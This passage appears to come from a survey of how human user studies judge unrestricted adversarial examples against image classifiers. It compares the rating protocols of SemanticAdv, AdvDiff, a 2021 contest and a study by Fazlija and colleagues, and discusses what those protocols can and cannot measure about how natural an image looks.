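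Other user studies measured different things. *SemanticAdv* (2019), which edits features of faces, found that people chose its altered picture as the more reasonable-looking one in 39.1% of trials. *AdvDiff* (2023) asked 20 people to find handwritten digits whose labels had changed, which tests whether the meaning changed rather than whether the image looks edited. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* describes a 2021 contest in which human referees judged both meaning and image quality. A picture that fooled the hidden model scored zero if its meaning had changed. Otherwise, it earned a fifth of a point for each of five levels of image quality.

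### Detecting an edit and finding it unnatural

Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study under the title "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and offered accurate raters a place on a leaderboard. They told raters to mark unnatural colours, greyscale pictures and unusually sharp edges as modified, and half the photographs rated were altered. The results therefore show what people notice when they are looking for edits, and someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice fewer of the changes.

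"Modified" also covers pictures that most people would not find strange, such as a photograph with an Instagram filter, which should get −2 under these instructions. A turquoise lemon should also get −2, but the rater would still recognise it as a lemon, so it would be a semantic adversarial example if it fooled the classifier.

The study did not include CiPer or any other attack with extracted noise. Its instructions suggest that raters might judge the sharpened and blurred versions differently. They would have reason to mark a visibly sharpened picture as modified, but a slightly blurred one might pass because they were told that real ImageNet photographs can be unclear. The study also did not include statistically natural adversaries such as the photographs in ImageNet-A. Those are unaltered, but some might not look unaltered to raters, since even the carefully selected real photographs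 in this study averaged only 0.5 to 1.0 on a scale that goes up to 2.
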